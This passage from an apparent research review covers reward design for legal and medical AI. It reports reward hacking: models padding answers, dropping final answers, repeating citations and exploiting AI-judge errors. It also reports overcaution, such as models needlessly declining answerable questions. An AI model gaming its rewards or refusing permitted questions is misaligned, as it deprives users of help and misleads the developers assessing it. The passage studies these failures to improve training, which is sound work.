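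Ministral-8B improved much more when it was trained on the contrast between good and bad answers than when it was trained only to imitate the good ones. On the 156 pairs of the test set proper, imitation raised its score from 56.4% to 58.3%. Training on the same data with DPO, which uses both the good and the bad answers, raised it to 91.7%.

Franzone and colleagues then tested the models on US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it got all the "yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training, it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. Most of the gain thus came from answering "yes" less often, which also made the model less accurate for tenants whose correct answer is "yes".

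Two larger models gained only 2.6 and 2.2 points on the housing questions. On 117 bar exam questions, Ministral-8B improved by 4.3 points, which is five questions and could easily be chance. In both US tests, the model received the relevant source and had to choose between a right and a wrong conclusion. The results are evidence that the ability to use a source carries over to another country's law, but the tests did not measure abstention.

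All of these results are about scoring answers. The team did not test whether the trained models write better answers themselves, and lists that test and a check by legal experts as future work.

### The cost of needless refusals

A chatbot that declined every legal question would never invent a case, but it would be useless. Severe penalties for error can push a model toward declining too often, and it can learn to hack its reward by not answering. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, training on illogical requests about drugs led GPT-4o-mini to refuse a quarter of valid requests.

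Franzone and colleagues measured how often the four models that wrote their answers declined questions they could have answered, and how often they answered questions they should have declined. The models attempted only 81% of the questions when they saw the supporting passage alone, and 75% when they saw it among others from a keyword search. When the passage was missing, they correctly declined 74%.

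These rates matter in ordinary use because most searches probably find the right law. If a search found the tenant's statute 80% of the time and the model made mistakes at the rates above, the model would decline 35% of questions. In well over half of those cases, the retrieved text would have contained the answer.

The marking rule leaves out this cost because it gives abstention a score of zero. If a refusal costs the user $c$ points and a wrong answer costs $L$, answering is better whenever

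$$p > \frac{L - c}{1 + L}$$

With $L = 3$ and $c = 0$, the threshold is 75%. If a refusal loses 1 point, because the tenant will probably give up on her deposit, the threshold falls to 50%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth giving, even though its expected score is negative.

A single threshold for all questions will be wrong for many of them. A law firm loses little when a chatbot declines to answer, since an associate can look up the statute. A tenant with no lawyer loses more from a refusal and is also less able to notice a wrong answer, so both $L$ and $c$ are higher for her. In medicine, a wrong dose can do irreversible harm, which is a reason to set a high threshold. But someone who gets no answer about chest pain may wait until morning to seek care.

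A partial answer is often better than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking a question, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" does not capture this. A chatbot that is unsure whether the limit is 30 or 45 days can still tell the tenant to write to her landlord now, give him her new address, keep a copy and check the current limit with a tenants' advice service, because that advice is sound under either limit. A chatbot that cannot tell what is causing chest pain can still be confident that the person needs urgent care. Raters should give such answers more credit than a bare refusal, but mark them down if they leave out, from caution, something the model had good evidence for.

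Preference data can reduce both unsupported answers and needless abstentions if it includes examples of both. After Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on the combined data, it preferred abstaining in 78% of general cases where the documents were insufficient, up from 30%, and answering in 93% of cases where they were sufficient, up from 74%. These figures rest on roughly 50 pairs of each kind, but they suggest that a model can learn to abstain without becoming more likely to refuse questions it could answer.

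## Rewards for the look of legal work, and checks against the law

If a reward increases with features such as the headings, citation and draft letter in answer B to the tenant, a policy can raise its score by producing more of them without improving the legal work, which is a form of reward hacking.

Citations, terms of art and length are tempting to reward because in lawyers' work they usually reflect expertise. A lawyer who cites six cases has normally spent hours finding them and reading at least part of each. A language model can write a citation as easily as any other phrase, so once training has taught it to cite more, the number of citations is weak evidence of research.

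Software can also count these features with very little computation, and a rater notices them in seconds, while checking that a case supports the point it is cited for takes far longer. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) argues that law is especially exposed to this problem because lay readers take dense citations and Latin phrases as signs of authority.

Developers of legal models reward form. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for following the formatting rules of legal documents and for writing out intermediate steps before the final answer. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, an AI grader gives points for a formal, neutral and objective style. Some reward for form is reasonable, since a court may reject a badly formatted brief, but points for form could outweigh points for being right.

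### A model trained only on appearance

Sahoo and Shenk tested the extreme case, in which correctness earns nothing. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored this line:

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

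Here $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ stand for the number of citations, legal terms and words, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at three. The starting model averaged 108 words, and the reward for length kept rising until 308. A 50-word answer therefore loses about 0.26 points for length, while a 300-word answer gains 0.86. If the tenant's two answers had these lengths, B would lead by 1.1 points before its citation was counted.

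The table shows results on 320 questions, 20 from each of 16 tasks, that the training had not covered.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

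Accuracy collapsed because the model stopped giving answers. It did worse on every task and got nothing right on nine of them. In one example, the starting model correctly replied with only "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about the same contract clause, with no citations or legal terms, and never answered.

Accuracy on the questions the model did answer seems to have improved, but Sahoo and Shenk treat this as weak evidence that it kept its legal ability, since it gave only about 35 answers after training. The mix of tasks also changed, and about half of those answers came from two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a sentence overrules an earlier case. On these two tasks combined, the model was right about two thirds of the time both before training (23 of 35 answers) and after (12 of 18).

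The most important limitation is that responses could not exceed 256 tokens. Their average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over its second half, and ended at exactly 256. Since the prompt asked for the answer last, the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help to settle this. If the missing answers then appeared, the problem would be length rather than avoidance, and a developer could fix much of it by asking for the answer first.

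The experiment used one model, one training run and a reward that the researchers wrote by hand, with no human ratings. It compared the model before and after training, so it is good evidence of what this reward does, but it does not show that lawyers' ratings would produce a similar reward.

### Whether the reward favours evasion

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the optimal strategy under any reward that measures only surface features and doesn't penalise a missing answer. They assume the model can write equally long and citation-heavy text whether or not it ends with an answer.

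But under that assumption, never answering and adding "Answer: Yes" to every equally elaborate response are both among the best policies. They earn the same maximum reward, so evasion has no advantage. Until the length reward reaches its maximum, answering scores very slightly higher, because the two additional words earn about 0.009 points for length.

According to the second part of the proposition, never answering beats any policy that sometimes gives short answers. That is true, but those answers lose because they are short, and a short refusal would lose in the same way.

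Training could still have taught the model to answer less often, in the same way that it makes models more sycophantic. It reinforces whatever goes with a high reward among the model's own responses. The starting model usually stops after giving its answer, so responses that reached the answer line were probably shorter than those cut off at the length limit. Longer responses received higher rewards, so training would make the answer line rarer even though the formula doesn't include it. Comparing the rewards of sampled responses with and without the line would test this explanation.

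One proposed fix is to add points for correctness. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the original reward, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A correct answer would therefore need to be worth more than 2 points for a brief response to match that average.

This calculation assumes that the model always answers correctly. Sahoo and Shenk's correctness score is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that is right 55.6% of the time averages only 0.11. Correctness would then need a weight of about 19 for bare answers to score as well as longer ones. Reducing the reward for length is easier, and Sahoo and Shenk also recommend capping that reward at a length below the token limit.

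They also suggest a penalty for missing answers. This would bring back the answer line, but the model could avoid the penalty by guessing, and the penalty would also apply when the model was right to abstain.

Sahoo and Shenk designed a score from 0 to 1 to show when responses were becoming appearance without substance, but it depended almost entirely on length, the feature that training encouraged most. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and was no longer useful for telling responses apart. Developers need a warning measure that does not rely on the features the reward favors.

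### Whether learned reward models do better

A learned reward model scores the whole answer, so it could in principle give a low score to a long, well-cited response that applies the wrong statute. Huang and colleagues used LEGALREWARDBENCH, their set of 1,331 preference pairs on Chinese law, to test how well such models judge legal answers. About 30 language models wrote the answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model favoured the answer that the human-checked label marks as better.

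| Model | All pairs | Knowledge | Writing | All pairs, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM (fine-tuned) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 75.8 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (fine-tuned) | 78.1 | 77.1 | 72.6 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
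| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | 70.9 | 68.3 | 63.7 | – |

The best judges were general-purpose models prompted to compare the two answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.85%. Most models fine-tuned as reward models scored much lower, and Huang and colleagues conclude that general preference data transfers poorly to law.

Another possible explanation is model size. The fine-tuned reward models had at most eight billion parameters, and the leading general models are probably far larger. Among models of the same size and family, fine-tuning seems to have helped a little. The two reward models built on Qwen3-8B outscored Qwen3-8B by more than two points, and two of the three built on Llama 3.1 8B outscored that model.

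A model can be good at legal tasks and still judge legal answers poorly. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, judged 83.5% of the knowledge pairs correctly but only 54.8% of the writing pairs, which is close to guessing.

Some of the scores may also reflect a preference for longer answers. In tasks such as predicting the sentence or outcome of a case, the better answers were on average nearly twice as long as the worse ones (648 against 346), while in knowledge tasks the lengths were almost equal (450 against 436). The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% to 75% on prediction and 60% to 68% on knowledge, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.5% on prediction and 91.8% on knowledge. Such a preference would produce the smaller models' pattern, but weak legal knowledge could also explain it.

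To test whether good scores on the benchmark are useful in practice, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each question in two other legal benchmarks and let ten judges choose the best. The judges ranked in nearly the same order as on the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5's choices averaged 54.3 points and the weakest judge's averaged 50.9, compared with 51.0 for a single unselected answer. Choosing among four answers is a weak test of a reward model, because during training a policy can produce thousands of answers and drift towards whichever errors the reward model overlooks. An error rate of 13% may do far more harm if the errors all favour confident answers based on repealed statutes than if they are random.

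Giving the models a reference answer helped more than any other method tested. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.85% to 91.81%, and GPT-5.2's from 78.9% to 93.9% on the prediction tasks. It helped less with drafting, where a good pleading can differ greatly from the reference. GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 became less accurate on the writing pairs when given a reference.

Huang and colleagues also trained legal reward models on about 39,000 pairs, which GPT-5.2 had labelled using reference answers. The Bradley–Terry method lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.7% to 73.0%, but raised that of the older Qwen2.5-7B from 65.8% to 72.6%. A second method, which trains the model to write out its judgment, improved on both untrained models, raising Qwen3-8B to 79.0% and Qwen2.5-7B to 70.8%. Untrained Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given a reference answer than after training with either method.

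### What a source can settle

A judge grading a response can compare it with a reference answer that states the law, instead of inferring the law from the response's style. Software can make some of these comparisons directly by looking up part of the response in a reliable source.

| Check | Source | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | Database of decisions | Whether it supports the point and is still good law |
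| The quotation is exact | Text of the decision | Whether it comes from a dissent, or the next sentence limits it |
| The statute was in force | Dated versions of the statute | Whether it covers this tenancy |
| The exam answer matches | Official answers | Whether the reasoning was sound |

In the tenant's case, software could detect that answer B uses last year's limit if the database records when each version took effect. It could not determine whether she should sue over the deposit or accept half of it now, because that depends on how much she needs the money and how much trouble she can bear. The soundness of an argument is also mostly a matter of judgment. A checker can sometimes detect that a cited case contradicts the claim it is cited for, but competent lawyers may still disagree about whether the case applies to new facts.

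Even the simplest citation check has to use an actual source. Sahoo and Shenk tried a check of form alone, which accepted any name in the form "X v. Y" if both parts had at least three letters. It passed all 12 case names that their software extracted from the trained model's responses to 84 questions. Five of the 12 were "Boxx v. Long". The researchers did not look the cases up, so the study does not show how many were invented. At least one of the odd names, "Shoe v. Washington", was probably a shortened form of the well-known *International Shoe* decision. Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding only citations that software can find in a case database.

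Such a check would stop rewarding invented cases, but other citation errors are harder to catch. Liu and colleagues report that the best system in their tests reached an F1 score of 68.8%. For every system, the hardest errors to detect were citations to real cases that do not say what the brief claims. These are also the errors most likely to affect the outcome of a case. If a reward penalized only the errors the checker catches, the policy might learn to cite real cases for propositions they don't support.

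A checker can also reject correct citations. Liu and colleagues found that public databases often lack official page numbers, which makes a correct reference hard to confirm. Training on such a check could teach a model to cite the best-catalogued cases instead of the most relevant ones. Newer models still need checking, because the rate of false citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT.

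### Training on checkable rewards

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained three seven-billion-parameter models on questions about Thai commercial law. The prompt included about ten sections of law found by a search. A response earned up to 1 point for the required format and half a point for citing only sections it had been given. It could earn another point depending on how closely its citations matched the correct sections. Each check counted only if the response had passed the one before.

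The researchers added a reward for the answer itself, based either on its similarity to a reference answer or on the judgment of a larger AI model. The table shows the results for one of the three models, OpenThaiGPT1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o assigned the scores in the last two columns.

| Training | Correct citations (F1) | Covers the reference answer | Consistent with it |
|---|---|---|---|
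| None | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Imitating reference answers | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Citation reward only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Citation and similarity rewards | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Citation and AI judge rewards | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The citation reward clearly improved citations. But when it was the only reward, the answers became slightly worse than before training, and even the citations were less accurate than when the answer was also rewarded. A developer who rewards only what software can look up may therefore get well-sourced answers that help the tenant less.

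The gains carried over unevenly to tax rulings, a harder set of questions that training had not covered. With the similarity reward, OpenThaiGPT1.5's citation score rose from 0.19 to 0.25, but its coverage of the reference answer fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Qwen2.5, which had no additional pretraining on Thai text, cited less accurately after training with either reward. The search step also found far fewer of the right sections for the tax questions.

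On tax rulings, similarity to the reference answer had almost no relation to quality. In the tenant's case, an answer that gives 45 days can match the reference in nearly every word and still have the wrong number of days. The method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. A training run with the similarity reward cost about $85 in computing, against $216 with the AI judge. Having lawyers rate thousands of answers would cost far more than either.

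Policies can also game a reward that checks citations against real sources. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* tested a reward equal to the share of an answer's statute citations that match the name, number and wording of a real provision. With this reward active throughout training, the share rose from 0.542 to 0.934 and the number of citations per response rose from 3.2 to 12.5, but the score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

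The model had learned to repeat itself. If an answer cites two real statutes and one false one, two thirds of its citations are real. Citing one of the real statutes nine more times raises that share to 11 out of 12, or 92%, even though the false citation remains. Counting each statute only once would keep the share at two thirds, but the model could then pad its answer with different statutes that are real but irrelevant. Comparing the citations with the correct sections, as in the Thai study, reduces the reward for both repetition and padding.

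The paper's remedy is to add one secondary reward at a time and regularly test the model on separate questions. When the test score stops improving, the method drops the reward and returns to the best earlier version of the model. In the same experiment, this kept the number of citations to 4.3 per response, and the score for applying the right statutes rose to 0.681. The method needs test questions with known answers, which many areas of legal advice lack.

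Reinforcement learning added little to the results in that study. Qwen3-8B began with an average of 0.641 on a benchmark of Chinese court cases, and supervised training on millions of examples raised it to 0.767. Reinforcement learning with rewards tied directly to the benchmark's measures then raised it to 0.768, and the full method with scheduled secondary rewards raised it to 0.779. In a related test, changing the order of the secondary rewards moved the average by up to 0.006, so the gain from 0.767 to 0.768 could be chance.

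The weight given to each part of the reward matters as much as the checks. In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal exam questions. A response earned 0.9 points for matching the official answer, 0.1 for its format and up to 0.2 for its legal reasoning, which an AI judge marked. A wrong answer could therefore earn at most 0.3, while a right one earned at least 0.9. This protects against the collapse that Sahoo and Shenk produced, but it doesn't ensure sound reasoning, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and then earns most of the reward.

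Cai and colleagues report that their model beat a general model of the same size by an average of 6.6% on two other legal benchmarks. Their model had also been trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so the gain can't be attributed to the checkable reward alone.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes going further by training models to translate legal rules into a formal language that a computer can verify. Tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples would supply the reward. For the tenant's statute, one test might have the landlord reply on day 29 and another on day 31. This could work well for deadlines, tax brackets and benefit formulas. A rule that depends on whether the landlord acted in good faith is much harder to test, because somebody still has to decide what counts as good faith.

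### Court decisions as rewards

Courts have already decided many questions that no database lookup can settle, so *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* took the correct answers for its Chinese training data from judicial documents. Earlier, in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) proposed using court opinions more broadly, as a source of feedback on how to act. He focused on fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as trustees and investment advisers to act in someone else's interest.

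Nay started with more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of this duty, and selected the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model, GPT-3.5, converted each opinion into steps. Each step described a situation, an action and a "legal reward", meaning the court's view of that action. In one example, a bank adds six expensive, poorly performing funds to its employees' retirement plan, and the legal reward is "negative". After filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

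Given the situation and the action, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted whether the label was positive or negative 78% of the time, compared with about half the time for always giving the same answer. Nay suggested that developers could use such data for reinforcement learning, but he did not train a model on it.

The 78% is weaker evidence of legal understanding than it seems. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels it later predicted, and Nay was still having paralegals check them. The descriptions can also reveal the answer, since an action such as failing to monitor a plan's investments already sounds like a breach. Several steps in the bank example begin with what the plaintiffs allege, which suggests the ruling came early in the case. At that stage, a US court generally asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach, so a "negative" label may record an unproven accusation.

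Court decisions have advantages over ordinary ratings. A judge hears both sides, gives reasons in public, can be reversed on appeal and doesn't work for the developer. Nay mainly argues that feedback should be based on something more reliable than human raters' opinions, because raters are inconsistent and often fail to foresee the consequences of an action.

One objection is that decided cases are not typical of legal disputes. Suppose 1,000 landlords miss the deadline for returning a deposit, and 900 of them pay as soon as the tenant sends a letter. The other 100 go to court, mostly because they have some defence, and half of those landlords win. A model trained on the judgments would learn that tenants in this position succeed 50% of the time, when 95% of all the tenants got their money. It might then advise a tenant not to bother with the letter. Records of settlements and complaints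 would help correct this, but they are often private.

The outcome of a case is also an unreliable label for whether the parties acted lawfully. A landlord who wrongly kept a deposit may win because the tenant sued too late or lost her photographs. A reward based on who won would then reinforce answers that treat keeping the deposit as lawful. The court's opinion usually gives the reason for the outcome, so whoever prepares the data has to read it closely enough to tell a ruling on the landlord's conduct from one on procedure or missing evidence.

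Courts also make mistakes. A higher court may reverse a decision, or a later court may overrule it. When the legislature amends a statute, judgments based on the old version become outdated, as do preference pairs. Each example therefore needs to record the court, the date and the later history of the case, and the developer has to remove or relabel examples as the law changes. Some errors will remain because nobody appealed. A model trained on them might correctly predict what a court will do but be wrong about what the law requires.

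## Criteria written by professionals

Much of what makes legal advice good cannot be checked against an official answer, database entry or court decision. An expert's rubric can cover some of these qualities. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace such rubrics to education, where they turn a teacher's unstated standards into criteria that another marker can apply.

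### From criteria to a reward

A lawyer first writes criteria that a reader can mark as met or not met. She gives each one a weight, which is negative for anything the answer should not contain. An AI judge then reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total:

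$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the tenant's question might have five criteria, and the last would deduct points for the error most likely to harm her.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the 30-day limit | +10 | met | not met |
| Says she can demand the full deposit | +5 | met | met |
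| Tells her to check that the landlord has her new address | +3 | met | not met |
| Provides a letter she can send | +2 | not met | met |
| Tells her that the landlord still has time | −8 | not met | met |
| Points | | 18 | −1 |
| Reward (points divided by 20) | | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Without the penalty, answer B would score 0.35 for its letter and its demand for the full deposit, while a reply that only referred the tenant to a lawyer would score 0. The penalty puts B slightly below the referral. If the lawyer who set the penalty had chosen 5 points instead of 8, B would score 0.10 and rank above the referral, so a small change in one weight can determine whether bad advice is ranked above a reply that gives none.

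*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of marking, raises negative scores to zero. B would then tie with the harmless referral, and training would not favor the referral over it. Rescaling scores so that the worst possible total becomes 0 and the best becomes 1 avoids the tie, giving B 0.25 and the referral 0.29.

An AI judge makes the marking affordable. In the setup used in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), one training run produces about 96,000 answers. A lawyer who took ten minutes over each would need 16,000 hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $100 an hour. Gemma 4 26B, a model anyone can download, would mark them for about $43 at the prices recorded in the paper.

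### Writing and checking the criteria

The largest public set of rubrics for law and finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, which sells expert data to developers. For this set, 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial questions with a total of 19,356 criteria. The legal contributors all had a law degree, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience.

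Each question has between 10 and 30 criteria. The expert assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10 within that level. Each criterion had to cover only one point, not repeat another criterion, and contain everything a marker needs to apply it. Some criteria penalise padding, such as one that deducts points for discussing section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant.

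A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked it against the drafting rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or invalid and agreed with the author on 93.9% of them, which leaves about one disputed criterion in a typical legal rubric of 17.

This figure is weaker evidence of expert agreement than it seems. A lawyer will usually accept a sensible criterion, even if she would never have written it herself, and she may not notice missing criteria. A stronger test would have two lawyers separately write rubrics for the same question, then compare how the rubrics rank the same answers.

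Experts agreed less when they applied the criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark answers to 101 of the questions, and the experts' kappa was 0.589, close to the 0.612 for the German physicians who marked whole answers against a reference. Splitting the judgment into small yes-or-no decisions did not remove disagreement, although PRBench's open-ended questions are much harder to mark than flashcards. Two of the three AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605.

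HealthBench (2025) is the corresponding benchmark in medicine, with 5,000 clinical conversations and 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave them positive or negative points. Akyürek and colleagues report that experts agreed more on marking, both with each other and with AI judges, in PRBench than in HealthBench. HealthBench is now a common source of training data as well as a test, so its criteria influence what medical models learn.

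### Training on rubrics in medicine

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, also from Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics work as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. In their main experiments, language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the sampled answers.

They also ran a smaller comparison that included rubrics written by physicians, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. In the rubric versions, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating instead of marking each criterion separately.

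| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians and rubrics written by models gave similar results when the models had a reference answer. This suggests that a developer could pay a physician for a good answer and have a model turn it into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat rating responses against a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

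GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards and also marked the tests, so the trained models may have learned its preferences. The scores do not show whether physicians would prefer the new answers. A multiple-choice science test provides better evidence because no judge has to assess the quality of an explanation. On that test, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the judge's ratings without rubrics.

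A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each question.

### Training on rubrics in law

The training of legal models has relied more on general criteria. For *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Unilaw-R1, developed their criteria with legal experts. The experts listed what a good answer needs and examined the errors of existing models. The criteria fall into three groups: style, legal elements such as the relevant facts and statutes, and the chain of reasoning. Fixed rules or an AI judge score the answers. The team then trained a separate reward model for each group of criteria on pairs of answers ranked by those scores.

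The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on Chinese law. Both GRPO versions started from the model trained to imitate reference answers. The outcome reward checked the final answer or, for style, the overlap in wording with a reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Elements (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| DPO on the ranked pairs | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
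| GRPO, outcome reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| GRPO, rubric-based reward models | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The gain on elements is the most convincing, because that test compares predictions such as charges and sentence lengths with known answers. On reasoning, which an AI judge scored, the rubric-based reward added only 0.41 points to the score from imitation. Lawyers did not provide any of these scores.

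The style reward measures how closely an answer matches real Chinese judgments in its legal vocabulary, sentence length and common phrases. An answer that applies a repealed statute in a court's usual wording could earn full marks for style. Involving experts does not prevent this, because they were right that style is part of good legal writing.

### How well AI judges match physicians

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as judges of clinical answers that physicians had already scored. The table compares the best general model on each of five tasks with the physicians' agreement among themselves. NEJM is the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

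| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Published NEJM case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

No model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and a developer could not have guessed which one to choose. On the landmark cases, which use a 19-point rubric, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three leading models on the case conferences, where it gave an average score of 71% and the physicians gave 88%, but it was the most lenient on the emergency cases.

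PRBench's AI judges did better relative to experts, probably because they had simpler decisions to make. Some yes-or-no criteria are still harder to judge than others. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models mark reports on AI research, the models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that required critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that required a list or more depth. In law, an AI judge can probably tell more reliably whether an answer mentions the forwarding address than whether it deals properly with the landlord's best argument.

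Adding marked examples to the judge's prompt is an easy remedy, but the results are mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch used five examples to raise the judge's accuracy in marking chemistry exam answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 marks but made 32 others wrong. In the medical study, five examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on the NEJM Healer cases from 76% to 67%.

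Retraining the judge on experts' scores worked better. Buckley and colleagues retrained a 32-billion-parameter model using only 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points, and on three tasks it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. The retrained judge also learns the panel's habits, including any leniency, so its agreement with those physicians does not show that their standard is good.

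### When marking errors matter

Plesner and colleagues argue that training can succeed with an imperfect judge. They trained small Qwen3 models on HealthBench and PRBench with up to 12 judges, then had three leading AI models score the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge captured 95% of the available improvement on average, at about 1% of the leading models' marking cost.

Judges that agreed more closely with the leading models did not always produce better policies. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok 4.20. Training with a very weak judge could make a policy worse, and the smallest policy ended well below its starting score when trained with LFM2 24B, the judge with the lowest reported agreement.

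This is compatible with the medical study, because the effect of a marking error depends on whether it favours some answers over others. Suppose a judge wrongly credits any unmet criterion with probability $f$ and misses any met criterion with probability $g$. If an answer deserves $S$ points, its expected total is

$$(1-f-g)\,S + f\sum_j w_j$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the question, so the answers keep their order on average as long as $f + g$ is below 1. With both error rates at 20%, the expected gap between answers A and B shrinks from 19 points to 11.4. In a single marking, A still outscores B about 90% of the time. Over thousands of answers, the mistakes largely cancel. Plesner and colleagues found in earlier work that random errors in up to 20% of coding-test results lowered a trained model's score by only about one point.

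A judge, human or AI, that is equally harsh on all answers does not change their ranking. The low marks Claude gave on the NEJM case conferences would therefore affect a published score but might not harm training.

A judge's errors are much more dangerous when they are tied to a particular kind of answer. Suppose a judge treats the sentence "deposit deadlines vary by state" as if it applied the 30-day limit. If 2% of the starting model's answers contain this sentence and the judge correctly fails all the others on this criterion, the judge is right 98% of the time. But the sentence earns 10 of the 20 points, a reward gap of 0.5, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 training multiplies the odds of producing it by $e^5$, about 148. This raises the share of answers with the sentence, and therefore the judge's error rate, from 2% to 75%.

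A developer who measures agreement only before training would miss this. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on fixed answers and did not run a dedicated test for exploitable errors. Their training also had no effective KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. One possible warning is that when Qwen3 8B judged a policy that started from the same model, the policy ended below its starting score, although the judge agreed fairly well with the leading models. The cause is unknown, but a policy may easily find errors that its judge shares.

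Their conclusion also relies on AI models to do the final marking. Two people experienced with rubrics checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's marks and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. If the training judge and the final markers all give credit for the same empty phrase, the policy will appear to have improved.

### Credit for content that is absent

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) documents errors of this kind. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met, an error Fan and Yoon call "vacuous credit".

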